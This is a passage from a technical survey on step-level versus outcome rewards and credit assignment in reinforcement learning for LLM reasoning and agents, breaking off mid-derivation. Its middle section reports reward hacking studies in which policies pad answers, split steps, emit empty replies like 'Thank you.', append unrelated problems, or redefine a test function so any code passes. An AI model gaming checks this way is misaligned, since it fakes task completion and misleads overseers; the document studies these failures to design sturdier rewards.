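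The step-level comparison also works poorly alone. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with different mixtures of the attempt-level and step-level weights. The attempt-level weight alone reached 85.9%, the step-level weight alone 84.6%, and an equal mixture 93.1%. Giving the step-level weight a larger share at steps where the model's response had been less probable raised this to 96.9%. Shuffling these shares among the steps of each attempt lowered the result to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got the larger shares.

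### Credit for a useless action

GiGPO scores an action by what happened after it, including the agent's later actions. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes an ALFWorld task in which the agent has to put a cooled pot on a stove. On four visits to the same state, the agent washed the pot in the sink, which doesn't cool it. One of these attempts succeeded because of later actions, and three failed. GiGPO gave washing the pot a weight of $+4.13$ in the successful attempt and $-0.74$ in each failed one. The average is $+0.48$, so this batch taught the policy to wash the pot more often.

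The reverse also happened in a WebShop task, where two attempts chose the correct flavor on the same product page and both succeeded. One finished in 8 steps, while the other took a less direct route through the store and finished in 23. Because of discounting, the same correct click received a credit of $+3.33$ in the short attempt and $-1.51$ in the long one.

AdaStep multiplies the step-level weights at each state by a factor that depends on how much the choice of action seems to matter there:

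$$w(s)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_a[\operatorname{Var}(\hat R\mid s,a)]}.$$

The numerator is the variance between actions, and the last term is the average variance among attempts that took the same action. Suppose a state has two equally likely actions. If they succeed 80% and 20% of the time, the numerator is 0.09, the last term is 0.16, and $w$ is 0.36. If they succeed 55% and 45% of the time, $w$ is only 0.01. Wang and colleagues prove that this factor minimizes the expected squared error of the scaled weights if the visits are independent. Repeated visits within one attempt are not independent, because they share an outcome.

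With this factor, washing the pot gets $+0.86$ once and $-0.56$ three times, so its average becomes $-0.20$. The correct click gets $+1.07$ and $+0.35$. AdaStep shrinks all the step-level weights at a state together, without identifying washing as useless. Useful actions at that state therefore lose credit too, and washing still gets positive credit in the successful attempt.

Estimating the factor takes at least two different actions with two results each. States with less data keep the full step-level weight, even though the evidence there is weakest. Dropping the step-level weight at those states lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 82.4% to 80.1% on WebShop and from 97.6% to 92.2% on ALFWorld, so a noisy comparison is apparently better than none. AdaStep beat GiGPO on every measure for three models and three benchmarks, by 0.5 to 9.4 points, while the time spent computing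 credit rose by about 1%.

### Credit as a causal effect

Washing the pot gets credit because it came before a success, not because it caused one. Zhang defines credit as a causal effect instead. Take the situation just before an action $a$, replace $a$ with a reference action $a'$, let the same policy continue in both cases, and compare the expected rewards:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{\,a})-R(\tau^{\,a'})\;\big|\;\text{same state before the action}\big].$$

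A step's credit $\Delta$ depends on the reference action $a'$. If $a'$ is a fresh sample from the policy, $\Delta$ is the advantage, which is $+0.3$ for step 1 of the three-step example. If $a'$ is a particular bad idea that leaves a 20% chance of success, the same step's credit is $+0.6$.

If a trainer can restore the exact state and run both actions from it under the same conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$, a result Zhang states as a proposition. The estimate needs no model of the task. VinePPO comes close to this for text. For agents, the trainer also has to restore files, web pages, clocks and anything else that affects what happens next. Even for text, Zhang distinguishes restoring the model's internal state during generation from feeding the text back in, which can introduce small differences. Repeating supposedly identical branches measures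 this noise.

A record of past attempts may not be enough. In Zhang's counterexample, a hidden coin decides which of two actions the agent takes, the text before the action is always the same, and every attempt succeeds. Two different worlds fit this record:

| Hidden coin | Action taken | Result | Other action in world A | Other action in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | Success | Failure | Success |
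| Tails | 0 | Success | Success | Failure |

In world A, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 succeeds half the time, so the effect of choosing action 1 over action 0 is $+\tfrac12$. In world B it is the other way around, and the effect is $-\tfrac12$. The logs are identical in both worlds, so no method that uses only the text, the actions and the rewards can determine even the sign of the credit, however much data it has.

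Ordinary policy gradients remain valid despite the counterexample because the model samples each action at random, with probabilities that depend only on the text it has seen. If the log contains all of that text, comparing attempts with the same text amounts to a randomized experiment on the next action, and hidden facts about the environment add only noise. The problem arises when the action depended on something the comparison leaves out, such as the coin in this example.

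GiGPO can run into this problem because it matches states by what the agent currently observes, while the agent's choice also depends on what it did before. Suppose an agent reaches the same stove in two attempts and sees the same text. In one, it has already cooled its pot, so it puts the pot down and succeeds. In the other, it hasn't cooled the pot, so it goes looking for the fridge and runs out of time. GiGPO then credits putting the pot down with a success that depended on the earlier cooling. Matching the full history would remove the bias, but few attempts would then share any states.

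### Replaying only some steps

Restoring states avoids these problems but is expensive if the trainer does it for every step. Hu (2026), in *CREDO*, proposes to predict the credit of every step and to check only some of the predictions by replay. A language model scores each step against a list of criteria, and a small linear model turns these scores into a predicted credit $c_t$. The trainer then selects each step for replay with a known probability $p_t$. For a selected step, it restores the state after the step and runs $M$ continuations, restores the state before the step and runs another $M$ with a newly sampled action, and takes the difference $\Delta_t$ between the two average rewards. The weight of the step is

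$$\hat C_t=c_t+\frac{S_t}{p_t}\,(\Delta_t-c_t),$$

where $S_t$ is 1 if the trainer selected the step and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by $p_t$ compensates for the steps that are not replayed. Suppose step 1 of the example has a true credit of $+0.3$, the prediction is $-0.1$, and the trainer replays a quarter of the steps. If replay were exact, the weight would be $-0.1$ the three times out of four that the step is not replayed and $-0.1+4\times0.4=+1.5$ the one time it is, which averages $+0.3$. The weights are therefore correct on average however bad the predictions are, as long as the restored states are accurate and the trainer fixes the predictions and probabilities before the replay.

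Bad predictions do add variance, 0.48 in this case, and so do the replays. With two continuations on each side, the variance of $\Delta_t$ is $(0.8\times0.2+0.5\times0.5)/2=0.205$. Selecting only a quarter of the steps multiplies this by four, and adding the 0.48 brings the total to 1.3. The attempt's own outcome minus 0.5 is also an unbiased weight for this step, with a variance of only 0.16. With this prediction, replay can have a lower variance only if the trainer selects more than half of the steps and runs at least three continuations on each side. With exactly three, it has to select at least about 93% of the steps.

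Replay is more useful where the result is already certain, because all continuations then agree. Replay correctly gives the step a weight of zero, while the outcome minus a constant baseline still gives it a large one. This probably helps explain why VinePPO worked with one continuation per step. Hu also derives how to divide a fixed budget between steps. The trainer should replay a step more often if its prediction is likely to be wrong or the step has a large effect on the gradient, and less often if replaying it takes a lot of compute.

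Hu has not tested the method on a language model. He plans experiments on AppWorld and other agent benchmarks, and does not claim that the method improves results. The only completed check is an exact calculation for a toy problem with two decisions. With the correction, the average gradient was right whether the predictions were perfect, all zero or reversed in sign, but the variance rose from 0.93 with perfect predictions to 1.67 with all zeros and 3.88 with reversed signs. Without the correction, reversed predictions gave a gradient in exactly the wrong direction. The calculation confirms the algebra, but does not show that replay is a better use of the budget than collecting more ordinary attempts.

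## How models exploit step rewards

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without completing the intended task, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. Separate step rewards give the model more to exploit than step credit derived from outcomes, which still depends on one check of the finished attempt.

Step rewards are easier to exploit partly because they require more judgments. In an update on 512 ten-step answers, grading with an answer key takes 512 judgments, while grading with a process reward model takes 5,120. If 1% of the model's scores are badly wrong, each update includes about 51 bad scores, and those that are too high reinforce whatever behavior produced them. Even with a perfect scorer, the policy can change its reward without changing its reasoning, because it controls how many steps it writes and where each one ends. How it does this depends on how the trainer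 combines the scores.

| Rule | Honest attempt | Reward | Exploit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores, plus 1 for a correct answer | Three correct steps and a correct answer | 4 | Ten true but useless steps and no answer | 10 |
| Average of the scores | Two correct steps and two wrong ones | 0.5 | The same solution with one correct step split into seven | 0.8 |
| Sum after subtracting 0.6 from every score | Steps scoring 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 on a hard problem | −0.2 | Stopping before the first step | 0 |

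### Padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed the first exploit in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using Qwen2-1.5B, a small model. They labeled steps automatically, as *Math-Shepherd* had, trained a process reward model on the labels, and added its scores to the reward for a correct answer. The policy solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training and 30.6% after training on outcome rewards alone. With the step scores added, its accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

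When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy wrote a few short headings, such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and then kept adding steps. The later steps in such answers were single words or emojis. Some scored only 0.12, but they still raised the total, which reached 146. In the main experiments, a correct answer earned a reward of 5, so 42 steps scoring 0.12 each would add slightly more than solving the problem.

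One remedy is a fixed penalty for each step, which Gao and colleagues tested on correct solutions that they had padded by hand. The padded versions could still get a higher total than the originals. A penalty of 0.2 outweighs the scores of single-word steps, but repeating a step that scores 0.9 still raises the total, and a penalty above 0.9 would make nearly every useful step lower it. Normalizing each solution's reward by its length also failed when the padding repeated the last sentence often enough. Capping the scores worked better. The trainer subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so no step can add to the total. Accuracy was then 30.3%, about the same as with outcome rewards alone, so in this case the cap removed the exploit without making the step scores useful.

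Models also pad their output outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. At first the reward measured how many of the human points the critiques covered, and the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also included precision worked for longer, but late in training the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

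Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns of the same problem in agents that fill in web forms. If the agent gets a reward just for filling a field, it learns to keep filling fields and never submits the form. This is a practitioner's warning, and the book reports no experiment that measures the effect. Verma recommends giving the reward only when a check of the page confirms that the field holds the right value. This avoids rewarding mere clicks, but an agent could still collect the reward again by clearing the field and refilling it. If clearing the field also subtracts the reward for filling it, the reward becomes a difference in potential and the loop yields no net reward.

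### Splitting and merging steps

Averaging step rewards removes the direct gain from adding steps, but the reward then depends on how the solution is divided into steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a scorer that reasons in writing about each step, marks it, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In one of the four designs they compared, the share of steps marked correct made up 40% of the reward and the verdict 60%. The policy learned to break simple operations into many small steps. One problem took it 19 steps at update 80 and 39 at update 270, with single additions spread over several steps. If two steps are wrong in both versions, the share of correct steps rises from 89% to 95%. Long solutions were also harder to mark, and the scorer found few of the mistakes in them. The model trained with this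 design had the lowest test accuracy of the four.

Another of the four designs had the opposite effect. It gave each step of a $K$-step solution a reward of $1/K$ if correct and $-1/K$ if wrong, and then normalized these rewards over all the steps in the group. The rewards of a fully correct solution add up to 1 whatever its length, but the normalization favors correct solutions with fewer steps. If a group has two correct solutions, one with ten steps and one with a single step, it has ten rewards of 0.1 and one of 1, with a mean of 0.18. Each step of the long solution is then 0.08 below the mean. Its first step is credited with the sum over all ten steps, $-0.82$, while the single step gets $+0.82$. (Dividing by the standard deviation does not change the signs.) The process version of GRPO has the same length bias. Without an extra penalty to prevent it, the policy learned to put its entire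 solution inside one pair of step markers.

### Stopping early

If most steps have negative rewards, a model may get the highest total by writing as little as possible. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on process rewards alone, measured relative to their mean. The model's answers grew shorter until it produced only short, meaningless strings.

Their explanation concerns answers that start with low scores and improve later. Suppose the first $t$ tokens have an average weight of $-a$ and the next token has a weight of $+b$. If the gradients for different tokens are about equally large and roughly at right angles to each other, one update changes the log-probability of the text up to that point in proportion to

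$$b-a\,t.$$

Fifty tokens at $-0.1$ and one at $+0.8$ sum to $0.8-5=-4.2$. The policy becomes less likely to write the opening, so it reaches the good part less often.

The proof, which Ding and colleagues call incomplete, shows that one sampled text loses probability but not where that probability goes. It could go to a better opening as easily as to a shorter answer. Their formula weights each token by its own score minus a constant, which is a baseline and so cannot, on average, make the policy stop early. (The constant does matter if the trainer sums the scores to the end, as in the last row of the first table.) A more likely cause of early stopping is that the scorer gave short, empty text higher scores than the reasoning it replaced.

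### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

The most thorough study of these exploits is by Cheng and colleagues, whose method PURE replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum. They got the idea from how people choose among finished solutions with process reward models, where they often rate each solution by its lowest-scoring step.

Their scorer was good for early 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the human labels in PRM800K to classify steps as right or wrong. Its F1 score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, was 57.5, slightly above the previous best of 56.5. They then trained the base models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. They trained each model in three separate runs, using the scorer alone, correct answers alone, or the scorer plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems.

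Summing the scores caused training to collapse at about update 25, with or without the correct answers. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

One failed answer from their training data shows how this happens. Its first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with four mistakes. The table gives the scores and three possible weights, leaving out the baseline. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas below.

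| Step | Score | Sum to the end | Minimum-score return | Reweighted sum, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plan | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2, plan | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 3, plan | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4, correct | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5, mistake | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6, correct | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7, mistake | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
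| 8, mistake | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9, mistake | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

Summing the step rewards reinforces every planning step and discourages every solving step, including the two correct ones. A policy trained with these weights learns to plan and then stop.

PURE finds the worst step $w$ and gives every step up to and including it the minimum score. Later steps get zero, since they did not lower the minimum:

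$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_H) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues change the scores instead and let the code add them up as usual:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

The fraction gives low scores more weight. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and all the others drop to zero, so the sum equals $G_t$. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 45.6% at $T=0.1$, the paper's chosen setting, and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1, so a closer approximation to the minimum isn't necessarily better.

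Padding cannot raise a minimum, and the return always stays within the range of a single score. When all the scores are positive, though, the formula can favor a weaker step over a stronger one. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.5 and the steps after the next one will all score well. If the next step scores 0.9, its return is 0 because the worst step came earlier. If it scores 0.2, it becomes the worst step and its return is 0.2. Giving every step the overall minimum would fix this, since the two returns would then be 0.5 and 0.2. The flaw probably did little harm in these experiments because the scorer tends to give wrong steps negative scores, and a step that lowers the minimum to a negative score correctly gets a negative return.

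With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 updates. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Answers only | Scorer only | Scorer plus 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

The scorer alone did about as well as correct answers alone, and the runs that used it needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. (This leaves out the cost of building and running the scorer.)

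The headline result, an average of 53.3% for the combined run against 48.3% for the answers-only run, is weaker than it looks. AMC23, a competition set of 40 problems, accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points. The combined run scored 82.5% on it and the answers-only run 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. On AIME 2024, the combined run did worse, with 20.0% against 23.3%. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, which favors lucky results on small tests. With the other two base models, the combination gained 3.8 and 2.7 points over answers alone. These gains are better evidence for the combination because AMC23 contributed only 1 point to the first and nothing to the second.

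### Hacks that the minimum does not prevent

When the scorer was the only source of reward, the minimum delayed hacking but did not stop it. At update 270, the scorer's rewards were still rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the scorer alone. They describe three hacks, each with a different cause.

The first is planning without solving, which came from summing the step scores. When asked to compute $1/\cos^2 10^\circ+1/\sin^2 20^\circ+1/\sin^2 40^\circ$, one policy wrote seven steps under headings. It named suitable identities, explained how to combine them, and ended by saying that adding the results would give the final value, without ever giving that value. Cheng and colleagues note that exploiting a high-scoring pattern can also be useful, for example when the pattern is checking one's work.

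The second hack came from a badly chosen baseline. For every remaining step, the trainer subtracted the average reward per step in the other answers. If that average is 0.1 and two answers each have reweighted scores that add up to 0.5, the first step of a two-step answer gets $0.5-0.2=+0.3$, while the first step of a ten-step answer gets $0.5-1=-0.5$. The training code split answers into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. Its whole answer then counted as one step, and the scorer had no separate steps to examine. One such answer, about a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32, placed the corners at coordinates that made one of the long sides 32 and arrived at $\sqrt{545}$ for a length that is actually 30. Dividing the baseline by the maximum answer length, instead of the number of steps, removed the incentive to use fewer steps.

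The third hack eventually ended the scorer-only runs. The policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing, and received a high score. Cheng and colleagues blame the scorer's design. It reads from left to right, so it judges each step without knowing whether anything follows, and "Thank you." is not incorrect as an opening. Taking the minimum of the step scores probably makes this worse. If each step of an honest solution has a 5% chance of a low score, the minimum is low for 40% of ten-step solutions, whereas a two-word reply is a single step with a 5% chance. When correct answers were available for a tenth of the problems, training remained stable, because an empty reply never earns the reward for a correct answer.

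Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found much the same with two public process reward models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on competition problems, with the reward models' scores as the only reward. The policy reached rewards above 0.9 with an accuracy below 4%, and they attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. Skywork's reward model estimates the chance of success, and when they used its score for the last step, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. When they used the lowest score that Qwen's reward model gave any step, the policy wrote almost nothing. The near-perfect rewards are better evidence of exploitation than the low accuracy, because so small a model can solve few of these problems anyway.

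Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with the wrong questions. Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's mostly stayed high. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, a policy exploited this weakness. After attempting the assigned problem, it added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The scorer's final verdict then applied to the added problem, and the reward rose to its maximum within 50 to 100 updates while test accuracy dropped to almost zero. A scorer that gave only a verdict, without marking any steps, failed in the same way after about 400 updates. The hack therefore requires a learned scorer but not step rewards. Rules that allowed exactly one answer and no text after it stopped the hack.

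A more accurate scorer is not necessarily harder to fool. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested process reward models from five families by changing the structure of solutions without changing whether their steps were correct. A scorer's accuracy on ordinary solutions did not reliably predict how well it withstood these changes, and different scorers failed in different ways. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' scorer led its benchmark, but their policies still found replies that fooled it.

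Rewarding a model for agreeing with a teacher avoids some of these problems. Verma points out that on-policy distillation has no learned scorer to exploit. The student also gains nothing from padding its answers, since the expected total of the token rewards is never above zero. It can still copy the teacher's mistakes and bad habits.

### Hacking outcome rewards

Models also hack outcome rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning on checked outcomes, on tasks that require using tools several times. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. It treats the difference as suggestive because it comes from one model family and one set of tasks.

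If a terminal outcome reward gives 1 for a correct answer and never more, a model can exploit it only through a fault in the checker, and even then earns no more than an honest solution would. If step scores are summed, a model can earn far more than any honest solution by padding its response with extra steps, even when every step is scored accurately. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum removes the benefit of padding, but the model can still exploit scoring errors.

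Cheng and colleagues also describe a failure of the outcome check. In one run, they combined the scorer with rewards for correct answers and doubled the weight of the process rewards. The checker accepted no highly repetitive answers until update 361, when it accepted some long ones, and training had collapsed by update 365. When they then gave no reward to answers that a repetition detector flagged, the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed. The process reward model did not catch the repetition either, so in this run neither kind of reward made up for the other's failure.

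The most direct comparison of dense and sparse rewards comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let the model redefine the function that runs the tests, so that any program passed. With the usual reward, given only if every test passes, all ten training runs ended in hacking. When they instead rewarded each test passed, hacking took over slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and hacking ended up about as common. The final success rate on honest solutions was only slightly higher.

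A plausible cause of the small delay is that early hacks were reinforced less strongly. Wong and colleagues found that the first 50 hacks in a run received a lower average advantage under the dense reward, probably because honest attempts now earned something too. Suppose a group has eight attempts. Seven are honest and pass 0, 10, 30, 50, 60, 80 and 90% of the tests, and the eighth overwrites the tests. Under GRPO, the hack gets an advantage of 2.6 if only a full pass earns reward and 1.4 if the reward is the fraction of tests passed. The hack still scores highest in the group, so the policy still learns it, but more slowly.

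In two runs with the dense reward, one of them without the loophole, the policy began to write longer and longer answers until all of them hit the length limit. Wong and colleagues think some partly correct programs received lower weights than these useless answers because the other attempts in the programs' groups had done better. They did not see this collapse with the all-or-nothing reward.

The dense reward in this study is partial credit for an outcome. The tests run once, on the finished program, and no one scores the steps that led to it. The model can therefore exploit either reward by overwriting the tests, and it gains nothing by adding, splitting or merging steps. The result is good evidence that finer outcome credit does not close a loophole in the checker, but it does not show whether a step scorer would have reduced the hacking or increased it.

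## Step and outcome rewards compared and combined in training

Researchers have compared step rewards with outcome rewards directly since 2022, when Uesato, Kushman and colleagues published *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a wrong step.

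Step and outcome feedback led to similar final-answer error, but outcome feedback needed fewer labels. Low reasoning error required either step labels or a learned reward model that imitated them. A reward model trained only on outcomes could imitate step labels, and later methods rely on this. Compared with the best earlier results, the best systems cut final-answer error from 16.8% to 12.7% and reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%.

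### DeepSeek's two verdicts

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) compared the outcome and process versions of GRPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The process version did better on GSM8K and MATH. The learning curves have no error bars, and the outcome reward came from a learned reward model, so the comparison doesn't show that step scores work better than checking final answers against an answer key.

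A year later, DeepSeek gave up on process reward models for DeepSeek-R1. It reported that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and to check for correctness. Automatic labeling was not good enough, and labeling by hand does not scale. A learned scorer is also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek still found such models useful for choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

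Much of the later work tries to get around these objections. Some methods learn step scores from outcomes, and others limit how the scores can affect the policy.

### A direct comparison on a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) also trained on GSM8K. They used GRPO and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model 140 times smaller than the one from 2022. Their outcome reward is 1 for the correct number. Their process reward is the fraction of steps whose results match the dataset's worked solution, with a penalty for very long answers.

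| Weight of the process reward | Weight of the outcome reward | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 |

The ten-point gap between the pure rewards is far larger than the sampling error, which is about 1.4 points for each figure on 1,319 test questions. The variation between training runs is unknown because each condition has only one figure.

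The gap is also weak evidence about step-level credit, because the process reward is a single number for the whole answer, so GRPO gives every token in an answer the same weight in all five conditions. The two rewards differ in the information they use. The process reward draws on full worked solutions, while the outcome reward uses only their final numbers. A small model that often fails can therefore still learn when its solution partly matches the worked one, but the process reward requires worked solutions to already exist.

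Contrary to what the 2022 study would suggest, the process-trained model's solutions were logically sound less often than the outcome-trained model's (22% versus 40% in a sample of 45 questions). They also differed more in length from the reference solutions, by an average of 6.5 steps compared with 3.6. The paper's abstract states the opposite on both points. The mixture with a process weight of 0.9 had the highest share of sound solutions, at 60%, although these percentages are rough with only 45 questions.

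### Learning the scorer from outcomes

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, address the cost of labels and retraining. Their method, PRIME, updates its scorer during training with the outcomes that the trainer collects anyway. The scorer $\pi_\phi$ is a second language model that starts as a copy of the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy. Each token's reward is

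$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

with $\beta=0.05$. Let $z$ be the sum of these rewards over a whole answer. The scorer's predicted probability that the answer is correct is then $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the trainer adjusts $\pi_\phi$ to make these predictions fit the observed outcomes. At the start the two copies are identical, so every token reward is zero and every prediction is 50%. A sum of $+1.39$ corresponds to a prediction of 80%.

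This kind of scorer doesn't require anyone to define or label steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced it, found that adding the automatic step labels from *Math-Shepherd* did not improve it.

Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned it briefly on worked examples, and compared PRIME with training on outcome rewards alone. After 240 updates, average accuracy on seven mathematics and programming tests was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% without it. The headline gain of 15.1 points is relative to the model before reinforcement learning, which scored 28.8%, so outcome rewards alone would have produced much of it. PRIME's lead over outcome rewards alone was 3.7 points in a run of 800 updates, and 4.4 points in a run with 16 answers per prompt instead of four.

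PRIME reached the control's training reward in 40% of the updates. An update took 680 seconds instead of 531, or 28% longer, so PRIME needed about half the time. (The paper gives the extra cost as 24%.)

The scorer had to be updated during training. A scorer trained beforehand on 500,000 additional answers was accurate at first but became less accurate as the policy changed, and the policy trained with it did worse too. Scorers updated on the policy's own answers became more accurate during training. This supports DeepSeek's concern about fixed scorers, but it also shows that retraining one need not take many resources.

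It is less clear that PRIME works by assigning credit to individual tokens. Let $z$ be the sum of all the token rewards, which is the scorer's overall score for the answer, and let $z_t$ be the sum before token $t$. The rewards from token $t$ to the end then sum to $z-z_t$, where $z_t$ is only a baseline. Apart from how it normalizes the rewards, PRIME therefore trains the policy, on average, to maximize the outcome reward plus $z$.

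One of the paper's own experiments bears this out. Cui and colleagues compared two ways of using the scorer, as a baseline and as a source of rewards:

$$\text{baseline: } R-z_t,\qquad\qquad \text{rewards: } R+z-z_t.$$

The second version learned much better, and they concluded that process rewards work better than value models. But the two weights differ only by $z$, which is the same for every token in an answer, so the gain can't come from dividing credit differently within the answer. It could come from the extra whole-answer reward or from lower variance. Near the end of a correct answer with $z=2$, $z_t$ is close to 2, so the first version weights the last tokens by about $-1$ and the second by about $+1$.

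PRIME's normalization may also contribute. It subtracts the average token reward of the other answers once for every remaining token, which causes the same kind of length effect as in the process version of GRPO.

### Adding a fixed scorer's average to the outcome

Most other methods keep a fixed process reward model. The simplest way to use one is to average its step scores over an answer and add the result to the outcome reward. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this blending and found that it did worse than outcome-only GRPO on all three models trained. The worst case was Llama-3.2-3B, whose average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 15.7% with blending and 23.6% without it.

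During training with the blended reward, the policy soon became almost deterministic, and its answers grew long and repetitive because extra high-scoring steps raised the average. A blended reward is still one number per answer, so it exposes the policy to the scorer's errors without assigning credit to individual steps.

### Filtering answers by their steps

Ye and colleagues therefore keep the step scores out of the reward. Their method, PROF, samples more answers than it needs and uses the scores only to decide which ones to train on. If it samples eight answers, six correct and two wrong, and needs four, it keeps both wrong answers and the two correct answers with the highest average step scores, because a balanced group gives GRPO the most contrast. GRPO then trains on these four with ordinary outcome rewards, so a wrong answer can't get a positive weight, however high its step scores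 are.

When there are more wrong answers than needed, one version picks among them at random. Another keeps those with the weakest steps, so that the update doesn't penalize sound reasoning that ended in a slip. (The printed algorithm ranks them the other way around and would keep the wrong answers with the best steps.)

The filter is meant to remove correct answers with flawed reasoning, the same problem that the 2022 study measured. Before training, 26% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as judged by a Claude model. Dropping the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of these flawed answers, compared with the 50% expected from dropping half at random, so the filter is only moderately selective.

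After training, the share of correct answers with flaws was 6% with PROF and 8% with GRPO. Outcome rewards alone seem to have greatly improved the reasoning, although the before and after figures come from different problems.

### Using step scores only when every answer fails

PROF can't help when all the answers to a problem are wrong. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only in that case. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, *VeriGate* is ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, it sums the step scores from each step to the end and normalizes these sums over all the steps in the group.

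After one pass of GRPO through the MATH training problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still failed every attempt on 40% of them. On a harder collection, the share was 78%.

The restriction seems to matter more than the step-level credit. The table shows the average of the six test accuracies reported for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
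| Outcomes only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| One score per answer, the product of its step scores | 10.0 |
| Step scores on every problem | 21.7 |
| Outcomes, with one score per answer when all fail | 26.7 |
| Outcomes, with step scores when all fail (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Once outcomes took priority, scoring separate steps added only 1.1 points to what a single score per answer achieved.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy gains nothing by raising or rescaling all the summed scores for a problem equally. The proof doesn't rule out padding an answer with extra steps. If step scores are never negative, an extra step increases the sum for every earlier step in that answer but not in the others. The policy can exploit this only on problems where every answer in the group is wrong.

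### Centering the scores of wrong answers

PROGRS, the method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, centers the step scores of wrong answers. A correct answer gets its full score as a bonus, and a wrong one gets its score minus the wrong answers' average $\mu$. In one example, a fluent but wrong solution to an optimization problem scored 0.736 while the wrong answers averaged 0.643, so its bonus shrank to $+0.093$.

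The paper argues that this subtraction lowers the variance without changing the expected gradient, like a baseline. That would be true if the trainer subtracted $\mu$ from every answer. The score vectors average to zero over all answers, but over the wrong ones alone they add up to

$$\sum_{\text{wrong }\tau}P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)=\nabla_\theta(1-p)=-\nabla_\theta p,$$

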